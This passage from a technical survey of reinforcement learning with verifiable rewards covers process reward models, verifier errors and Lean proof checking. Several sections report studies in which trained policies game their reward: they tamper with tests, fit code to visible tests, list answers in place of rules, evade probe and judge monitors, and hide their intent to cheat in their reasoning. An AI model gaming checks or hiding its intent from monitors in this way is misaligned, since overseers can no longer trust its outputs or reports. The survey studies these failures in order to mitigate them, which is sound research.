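| VeriGate's step advantages | 27.8 | 21.7 |
| step scores as outcome reward | 26.7 | 10.0 |

Using only verdicts, ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8 and Dr. GRPO averaged 26.6. The gate therefore matters far more than how the step scores enter the update. Even the crude product does slightly better than the verdict alone when the gate is used, but both versions do worse without it.

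The paper's headline figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. The absolute gains are smaller. VeriGate scored 3.0 points higher than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.6 points higher at 7 billion. AMC, another small competition test, accounts for 2.1 of the 3.0 points. The lead over Dr. GRPO is only 1.2 points.

Step scores can fail badly when the process reward model is used as the outcome reward without a gate. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way solved 31.16% of problems, compared with 71.11% under GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter policy solved 92.00%, compared with 92.33% under GRPO. These results do not establish that larger policies are safer, because Agrawal and colleagues also trained the two models differently. They updated all the parameters of the small model but only a small set of added ones in the large model,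 which may have limited how far the large model could drift.

A second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, also scored the trained policies' outputs. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the model it was trained against but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies got under 2% of the answers right, so the comparison shows that VeriGate's policy exploited its reward model less, but not that it was better at solving these problems.

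### How much of the reward is style

The wrong solutions that this process reward model overrated were longer than other wrong solutions, had more steps and repeated certain stock words. A policy can learn these features without getting better at mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that, after GRPO training against a process reward model, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when its responses were rephrased. Rephrasing shouldn't change whether the reasoning is valid, so a large part of the gain came from style.

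Tests on fixed solutions didn't predict these failures. Cheng and colleagues' process reward model had the best result on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, yet every policy trained on its scores alone learned to exploit it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge process reward models by how well they train a policy. Liu and colleagues also find that these models often beat outcome reward models at choosing among solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning.

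### Process rewards for code

For programs, a step is usually a line, and tests can provide the labels. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Dai and colleagues that used the same method as in mathematics. A language model completed partial programs, and automated tests on the completions determined whether each partial program was correct.

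Ye and colleagues label lines without generating continuations. They have a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, change one line of a correct program, either to alter what the line does or to rewrite it with the same effect. They then run the tests and label the changed line positive if the program passes and negative if it fails. Every line of the original program is also labeled positive. This gave 3,469 positive and 2,674 negative training examples from a few hundred MBPP problems. Some altered lines that were clearly wrong still passed the three tests per problem, so Ye and colleagues had to add tests before they could trust the labels.

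This method requires only one test run per changed line, but its labels measure whether a line fits one particular program. If the larger model switches to a different, equally valid way of storing a result, the later lines may stop working, in which case the new line gets a negative label. Continuations would handle this case better, because the model could write later lines to match. The reward also adds a score at the end of every line, so positive scores would favour longer programs for the same reason they favoured empty steps in mathematics.

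Ye and colleagues report a pass rate 10.5% higher than the base model's and 5.1% higher than with outcome-based training, with larger gains on more complex programs. They warn that the process and outcome reward models learned from different data, so the comparison isn't direct. The policy was CodeT5+, a small model by current standards, and the MBPP test set had only 100 problems. The result is encouraging for line-level scores, but it doesn't separate the benefit of scoring lines from the benefit of better tests and more informative training data.

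## When the policy learns to cheat the verifier

Policies can exploit the verifier, just as they can exploit a learned score. Some write programs that are fitted to the particular tests and pass them without solving the general problem. Others do everything the verifier checks but skip something it doesn't. A policy's code may also interfere with the tests if it runs alongside the test program.

A learned reward model offers some protection against test tampering because it scores a program without running it, so the tampering gains nothing directly. This protection lasts only while the reward model's training data contain no successful cheats, since the verifier labels those as passes.

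### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a faulty verifier makes a policy worse. Let p be the share of outputs that pass and q the share of passing outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q), which changes at the rate

(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

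The first term is the gain from passing more often, and the second is the loss from a larger share of those passes being wrong. The share of correct outputs falls whenever the loss exceeds the gain. For example, if the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 50%, correct outputs fall from 32% to 30% of the total.

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, wrong outputs that pass influence each update in proportion to how common they already are, which tends to make them more common. The second effect comes from features that outputs share. For instance, paying closer attention to tests quoted in the prompt might help a correct program somewhat and a program fitted to those tests much more, in which case learning to pass would also teach the policy to cheat. Shared features can also shrink q.

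In a simulation with a simple policy, correctness rose when 10% of passing outputs were wrong at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't, in general, reveal the errors. Imagine two training runs with the same prompts, random seed and verifier. Every output that passes is correct in the first run, but some of the same outputs are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the updates and records are identical, and an alarm computed from the record must go off in both runs or in neither.

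The same argument rules out guaranteed control. An update that makes wrong outputs rarer under one set of correctness labels would make correct outputs rarer if the labels were swapped. Neither more queries to the same verifier nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model changes this. But the proof only excludes a guarantee that covers every possible set of labels. A developer who knows what the task requires can rule out many of them, so a monitor may still work well on a particular task.

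### What a reward model learns from corrupted verdicts

A reward model fitted only to the verdicts has the same limit, because it is computed from the training record. It can even speed up cheating. Suppose honest attempts at hard problems pass 20% of the time and attempts to interfere with the tests pass 95%. If the reward model can tell them apart, cross-entropy drives its scores towards 0.2 for the honest attempts and 0.95 for the interference.

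Suppose a group contains eight failures, one of which is a botched attempt to interfere with the verifier. The learned score gives that attempt the highest advantage possible in such a group, so ranking failures would reinforce cheating before it had succeeded on that problem.

Refitting the reward model on the policy's latest outputs trains it on the newest cheats, labeled as passes, and enough of these can override what it learned in pretraining. Preventing this takes information beyond the verifier's verdicts, such as correctness labels for some of the passing outputs, examples of honest work, or a check on a property that cheating breaks.

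### Shortcuts in rule induction

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a check of the last kind. Their tasks describe several trains and ask for a logical rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual verifier only tests whether the rule gives the right label for each train shown, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule. The stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before testing, which makes a list of names fail without affecting a real rule.

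The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 250 of them in the hardest tier. A shortcut here is an answer that passes the usual check but fails after renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, all tasks | Shortcuts, hardest tier | Solved, hardest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
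| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Under the usual check, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on the hardest tier, well ahead of GPT-5. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models they tested that were trained without RLVR used shortcuts, but neither did two of the three OLMo models, which were trained with it. They also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

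Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one on each verifier. In the run with the usual verifier, the reward from that verifier kept rising after step 250 while the reward under the stricter check levelled off, and the two ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Each verifier had only one run, but the difference is large.

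The stricter check needs no correctness labels or learned model. It works because its designers knew that a rule shouldn't depend on the names of the trains. Fitting a reward model to the usual verdicts would not have taught it to prefer a rule to a list.

### Cheating inherited from training data

Cheating doesn't always start with reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task built around an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy writes both a solution file and a test file. The policy can solve the puzzle or tamper with one of the files, and the researchers can check which it did. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat.

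Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including fewer than 200 cheats (about 1.2%). At their peak, two of the six models cheated in 80% to 90% of their outputs. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly cheated. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, cheating began earlier when a larger share of the examples were cheats.

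The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a language-model judge flagged 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing programs as cheating, up from 3%. These programs were fitted to the visible tests, which is a different kind of cheating from the tampering the policy had learned. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A developer who labels a reward model's training data by test results would let in the same cheats. Removing the cheats before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero in this experiment, and the policy solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other condition.

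Khalifa and colleagues also reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75, which brought cheating below 20% while the policy's true performance kept improving. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also suppressed cheating, but true performance dropped, in one case to zero. On HumanEval, the penalty lowered the cheating rate from 38% to 15%.

The success of such a mild penalty is surprising, since a cheat still earns more than a failure. GRPO's comparison of each answer with its group's average may explain it. Any penalty puts cheats below average in a group where the other answers are correct, but in a group of cheats and failures, the cheats stay above average unless the penalty removes their whole reward. A partial penalty therefore works only where the policy already solves some of the problems honestly. The penalty also relied on an exact check for tampering, which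 a learned detector can only approximate.

### Audits and demonstrations

If no exact check exists, a developer can audit some passing outputs to find out whether they are correct. Moya and colleagues use the audits to push the policy away from the errors found. Correct and wrong outputs share many features, so a simple push could make both rarer. They therefore remove the part of the push that would change the overall pass rate:

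u = −λ [ h − g (g · h) / (g · g) ]

Here g is the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, h is the direction that makes the audited errors more common, and λ is the strength of the correction. Since u is perpendicular to g, it leaves the pass rate unchanged to first order, so any fall in wrong passes comes with an equal rise in correct ones. This again assumes that the verifier rejects no correct outputs.

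One test of the method used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a digit-replacement task. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a misleading hint that the verifier would accept if the model copied it. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of outputs on test prompts passed but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every passing output was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were audited.

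The task was designed to make cheating easy, and the audits were always right. Auditing a quarter of the passing outputs would also mean about 60 audits for a training step with 256 outputs, nearly all of which pass. A developer could feasibly run a larger test suite on that many outputs, but might then simply use that suite as the verifier. Having an expert read the code for each audit would be far too expensive. Fitting a learned score to the audit results could reduce the number of audits needed, but Moya and colleagues didn't try this.

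Demonstrations are another source of outside information. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the verdict by the output of a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that a person wrote the solution. The discriminator keeps learning alongside the policy, so it can respond to new habits. Unlike HERO's score, it can reduce the reward for a pass almost to zero. For a kind of output that makes up a share ρ of the demonstrations and π of the policy's outputs, the ideal discriminator gives

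D = ρ / (ρ + π)

A cheat that never appears in the demonstrations gets no reward. If 1.2% of the demonstrations were cheats, as in o4-mini's solutions, and half of the policy's outputs were cheats, a cheat would get a reward of 0.02 and an honest solution 0.66. A few bad demonstrations would therefore do limited harm, because the reward for a cheat falls as the policy produces it more often.

On the puzzle task with the faulty verifier, this method raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little cheating, while a policy trained only on the verifier's verdict collapsed into cheating. This is one of the clearest cases of a learned score, here fitted to demonstrations, keeping a policy from exploiting its verifier.

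### Discounting suspect outputs

Many developers have neither audits nor demonstrations and must rely on a detector. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a detector that reads the policy's internal activations. They trained two small models on LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the test function. In roughly the first ten steps, the policies often tried this but failed, because they wrote tests that their own programs couldn't pass. The policies went back to solving problems honestly until about step 25, then cheated again with a method that worked. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

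The policies went back to cheating because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. They did so sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B did.

To build the detector, Wu and Tang compared the model's activations on 60 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts or doing a job properly. None of the sentences concerned code. The average difference gave a direction in activation space, and outputs further along it looked more like shortcuts. The detector ranked a cheat above an honest output 97% of the time. During training, an output's reward r became

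r′ = r · (1 − α σ(z)) if z > 0, and r otherwise

where z is how far the output's shortcut score lies above its group's average, in standard deviations, and σ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z. The table shows the results for Phi-4-mini with α = 2. Wu and Tang measured cheating with the test function open to changes and the solve rate with it locked.

| Training method | Cheating | LeetCode problems solved |
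|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| blocking the direction while the policy writes | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| subtracting a penalty based on the shortcut score | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| discounted rewards | 24.9% | 12.0% |

For comparison, a policy that never had access to the test function solved 15.2%. Discounting also reduced cheating in Llama-3.2-3B, from 78.9% to 15.1%, and in two Qwen3 models.

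At α = 2, the formula does more than discount the reward. The factor is below zero for every output with an above-average shortcut score, so a passing cheat earns a negative reward. At α = 1, a cheat keeps up to half of its reward, and 84.0% of outputs were still cheats. The method therefore seems to work only when cheating earns less than failing, which matches the limit on partial penalties.

The comparison with the judge is less certain. Wu and Tang first describe the judge's penalty as part of training, but later say its result is weaker because it acts only after training.

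The researchers could check directly whether a policy had replaced the tests, so they could confirm that cheating fell. But they didn't show that the detector stays accurate when a policy trains against it. The shortcut direction barely changed during reinforcement learning, but the models they checked had trained without the penalty, so training didn't reward changing it.

### Penalties from probes and judges

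Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested what happens when the policy does have that incentive. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a similar loophole and penalised outputs that a detector flagged. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, and the other was a much larger language model acting as a judge. They did ten runs with each detector, and most of the policies still learned to cheat.

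Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with purely random errors by flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training.

The rewards help explain this. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing. Suppose a flagged output loses 3 points, every cheat passes, and a detector with random errors has accuracy a. A cheat then earns 3.5 − 3a on average, and an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a). Honesty pays better when

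s > 2(1 − a)

With a 90% accurate detector, the policy has to solve more than 20% of the problems for honest attempts to earn more reward than cheating. With an 80% accurate detector, it has to solve more than 40%. These thresholds rise if the policy learns to avoid detection. For example, if it solves 35% of the problems and the detector flags 5% of honest attempts, cheating earns more reward once the detector catches less than 70% of cheats.

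The policies learned to avoid detection. Against the probe, they first cheated in ways it already missed, and later their activations shifted so that it missed more. Against the judge, more of the cheating outputs included text that made them look legitimate. A probe trained on cheats from three earlier runs prevented cheating when Wong and colleagues repeated those runs with the same random seeds. It also suppressed cheating in new runs, although the policies' activations still shifted to evade it.

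An earlier report from the same team, *Steering RL Training* (2025), had more encouraging results. In three runs of 200 steps, a probe penalty reduced cheating to zero. The newer results are stronger evidence because they come from ten runs. Those runs lasted 400 steps and used a different probe, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

Penalties worked better with more capable judges, which lost less accuracy during training even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. The trained policy solved 19.4% of problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Without penalties, the share of runs that cheated fell from 100% to 60% on easier problems. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more, but at the highest setting 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers that merely satisfied the detector. Dropping flagged outputs from training instead of penalising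 them stopped the shift in activations, but policies could still cheat in ways the probe already missed.

Cheating can also become harder to see in a policy's written reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI in which a policy under stronger optimisation pressure hid its intent to cheat but kept cheating at a high rate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, also reports that a policy trained without a detector, but with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, cheated while claiming in its reasoning to solve the problem.

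A commenter on the forum post *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests that developers may avoid training against judges for this reason, since judges are among their best tools for spotting cheats. Results from Wong and colleagues support this concern. In three runs, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34%. A second judge is therefore a poor check on whether a penalty has worked. Wong and colleagues could tell only because their task allowed an exact test for cheating.

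## Proof checkers, where the verdict is almost exact

Proof checkers come closer than any other verifier used in RLVR to never accepting a wrong output. Lean, the checker in most of this research, is a language for stating theorems and writing proofs precisely enough for a program to check. Users usually build a proof from tactics, short commands that each change the list of goals still to prove. Lean turns the tactics into a single logical argument, and a trusted program called the kernel checks every step of it. The kernel's check covers every case of the theorem, so a wrong proof can't pass by luck, as a wrong program can when a test suite tries only a few inputs.

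### What the kernel certifies

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a careless translation of a textbook problem can become a different theorem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a linear algebra exercise that was missing the assumption of finite dimension, and a combinatorics problem whose assumptions contradicted each other, which makes any conclusion provable.

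Their automated checks covered five benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and proved 398 of them to be real faults. Neither number can be converted to an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions. More than half of the 398 faults come from one dataset, ProverBench, where the checks flagged 199 axioms (assumptions that Lean accepts without proof).

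Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Two provers solved none of 20 problems whose statements were unprovable. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three of the problems and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak can raise scores by making a benchmark easier.

In training, these faults do less harm than wrong verdicts on code. An unprovable statement produces a group of failures, which wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything false. If a statement is too weak, the model is rewarded for a valid proof of an easier theorem, which is still practice at proving. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, relied on this when they trained AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. A language model translated about a million problems into 80 million Lean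 statements, although it got only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems right at the first attempt. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, so it could succeed even on a false one.

Loopholes in the software around the kernel are more dangerous, because one trick can work on every theorem. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one tactic report success when no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs to this bug. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) found that a common interface to Lean accepted invalid proofs, so they exported each proof and checked it separately. AlphaProof's final check also confirms that a proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. According to *AIProver* (2026), the reward for Mistral's prover, Leanstral 1.5, excludes proofs that use non-standard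 axioms or the placeholder Lean users write for a missing proof.

### Learned guidance in provers

If the verdict on a finished proof is exact, a learned score can't improve it, but the score can help the policy find proofs it would otherwise almost never produce. Suppose a proof takes ten tactics and the policy picks a suitable one half the time. It writes the whole proof correctly once in 1,024 attempts on average, so more than 99% of groups of eight contain only failures. With a perfect predictor of progress, the policy could keep each good step and retry each bad one, and it would need to try about 20 tactics in total. Lean provides part of this feedback by rejecting tactics that don't apply, but it accepts valid tactics that don't help complete the proof.

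AlphaProof uses a learned predictor in this way. Its network proposes tactics and also estimates V, the negative of the number of tactics still needed. If a goal splits into several, V counts only the longest branch. A tree search then prefers tactics with a high value of

Q = γ^(−V − 1)

plus a bonus that shrinks each time the search tries the same tactic. With γ = 0.9, for example, a tactic predicted to need three more steps gets 0.81 and one predicted to need eight gets 0.48. If the prediction is too optimistic, the search wastes time on that branch, but the shrinking bonus eventually sends it elsewhere.

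The reward is −1 per tactic, which favours short proofs. Hubert and colleagues trained the network only on proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted and on some human-written proofs. The predictor therefore influences which valid proofs the policy learns from, but it can't make an invalid proof count as a success. Critics that leave the training target unchanged provide a similar safeguard.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Later versions of its network needed much less search to reach a given solve rate, but the tactic proposals and the value estimates improved together, so we can't tell how much the value estimates contributed. AlphaProof also had a way to deal with rare successes that didn't need a score finer than pass/fail. For each hard problem, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of related statements,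 many of them simpler, and AlphaProof trained on those. This raised the solve rate on past IMO problems from 43.7% with a long search to 58.3%, but it used far more compute.

In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an open prover on the same plan. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, Reaper-1, proposes tactics and predicts how many more a proof will need. They ran five rounds of search and training on about 25,000 problems, again learning only from proofs that Lean had accepted. Late in training, they also kept at most two of these proofs per theorem, choosing those with the fewest tactics.

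Reaper-1 solved 79.9% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, in 32 attempts. Kimina-Prover-RL, which is the same size and writes whole proofs, solved 76.6%. But each of Reaper-1's attempts was a search with thousands of steps, so the comparison doesn't show that the cost predictions helped. Kripner and Straka describe the value of a learned critic as an open question. An earlier prover, BFS-Prover, had done well without a critic, using a large policy and a simple search, and they don't know whether that result would hold for provers that search each subgoal separately.

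As training went on, Reaper-1's proofs used fewer tactics, but each tactic did more work and called more automated solvers. Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter proofs partly to better planning. The cost measure probably also encouraged the model to fit more into each tactic, because it counts every tactic as one unit, however long it takes to run. Every accepted proof is still valid, so here a flawed measure of progress wastes only computing time.

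Stronger general models seem to need less of this guidance. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave such models Lean's error messages and let them keep revising, with no tree search or learned value estimates. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of 672 university competition problems this way. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, h1 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, at an average of $121 per success. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system with language-model raters, succeeded in 76% at $317 with the same underlying model. AlphaProof Nexus did better on a sixth problem, where Lean timed out on all of h1's attempts.

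### Finer rewards from the checker itself

Lean can also provide finer rewards without a learned model. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried adding three hand-designed scores to a pass/fail reward. A score based on the number of tactics helped slightly, while scores for the power of the tactics and for the number of goals they closed did slightly worse than pass/fail alone.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trained provers partly on Lean's feedback on individual tactics, the steps of a proof. Compared with rewarding only the final result, this raised one prover's miniF2F score by up to 2.5 points, but a second prover gained only marginally.

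Lean checks whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a submission with 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel had accepted, but the main theorem depended on none of them and remained unproved. A reward for each accepted theorem would have given the submission credit for all 21.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, for which no exact checker exists. Checking the final answer doesn't help if the task is to prove something, so the reward has to come from a grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model for this job. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had experts score a sample of them as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader wrote a list of faults and a score s′, and earned

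1 − |s′ − s|

where s was the expert's score.

A grader could get this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate.

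The policy then wrote a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the honesty of the assessment for 24%. If the format is right and the meta-verifier finds no fault with the assessment, the rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Whether this teaches honesty depends on the grader. If a proof is fatally flawed and the grader detects the flaw with probability c, claiming that the proof is correct scores 1 − c on average, while admitting the flaw scores 0.76 − 0.52c. Honesty scores higher only if c is above one half. A grader like the general-purpose verifier described earlier, which caught 17% of a strong generator's wrong solutions, would teach the policy to claim that flawed proofs are correct.

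Shao and colleagues kept improving the grader as the policy improved. To label a new proof, they ran the grader many times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. A proof got a low score if enough of the harshest reviews held up, and a score of 1 if no review found a real fault. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labels entirely. If a single review has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw, eight reviews find it 57% of the time and 64 almost always do. But if the grader can't recognise a kind of error at all, more reviews won't help.

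Human experts marked the final competition proofs, judging five of the six IMO 2025 problems fully solved and giving the model 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. This is good evidence that the grader still tracked real quality after the policy had trained against it. However, the search that produced these proofs began with 64 candidates per problem and refined them for up to 16 rounds, so a typical proof may be much worse.

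DeepSeek later used this method for Speciale, the V3.2 variant described earlier. Formal proof has become a practical alternative for some of the same problems. In 2026, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six of that year's IMO problems in Lean for about $8 each, after people wrote the formal statements.

### JURY-RL: a proof decides whether the majority is right

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to train models on ordinary mathematics problems without reference answers. The policy writes eight solutions, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A separate pipeline translates the problem and candidate into Lean and looks for a proof. If it finds one, every solution with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

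The kernel is sound, but only 84.5% of the answers this pipeline accepted were correct. The figure for a language-model judge was 75.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to the steps before the proof check, such as translation. The pipeline also accepted fewer of the correct answers than the judge did, 88.0% compared with 96.1%.

To give the policy a training signal when no proof is found, the method falls back on ResZero, which ignores the majority answer and rewards each other answer according to how many of the remaining solutions agree with it. Suppose five solutions answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. With the paper's settings, GRPO gives the 15s an advantage of +1.20, the 9 an advantage of −2.26, and the 12s an advantage close to zero. If 12 is correct but the pipeline failed to prove it, training reinforces 15, a wrong answer.

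Even so, ResZero did better than the alternatives. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics, code and general tasks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| proof check, ResZero if unproved | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| proof check, nothing if unproved | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
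| proof check, random reward if unproved | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| proof check, majority rewarded if unproved | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

Training on proof checks with ResZero matched training on reference answers. Withholding reward when there was no proof lowered performance by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Rewarding the unproved majority answer instead gave a misleading signal and was much more harmful, lowering performance by almost ten points on the largest model.

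### What this means for code

When the verdict is exact, there are no lucky passes to average out, so learned scores lose the benefit that DeepSeek claimed for them in 2024. They can still help with rare successes and with assigning credit to steps, but provers can get both benefits without basing the reward on a learned score.

A developer could copy this approach for code by using a learned score to choose which partial programs to extend and tests to decide the reward. This is less safe than in Lean, where better search can only find more valid proofs, because better search against a thin test suite also finds more wrong programs that pass. If those programs are easier to reach than correct ones, the search will probably find them first, so good tests matter more when a learned score guides the search.

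A learned reward model could also save compute on verification, but only a little for proofs. In *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service, Lean checking takes 9% of the run time and generating the model's output takes 86%, so replacing the checker would save at most 9%. The saving could be much larger on software-engineering tasks.

Learned judgment can also help find faulty specifications. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to compare informal problems with their Lean versions, using a set chosen for its known errors. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so it could direct human reviewers but not replace them. Specifications are likely to matter more as provers improve. *Eureka* completed 850 of 866 program-verification tasks with an open-weight model not specially trained for them. The verdict on such programs is as exact as in mathematics, provided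 someone has correctly stated what the program should do.
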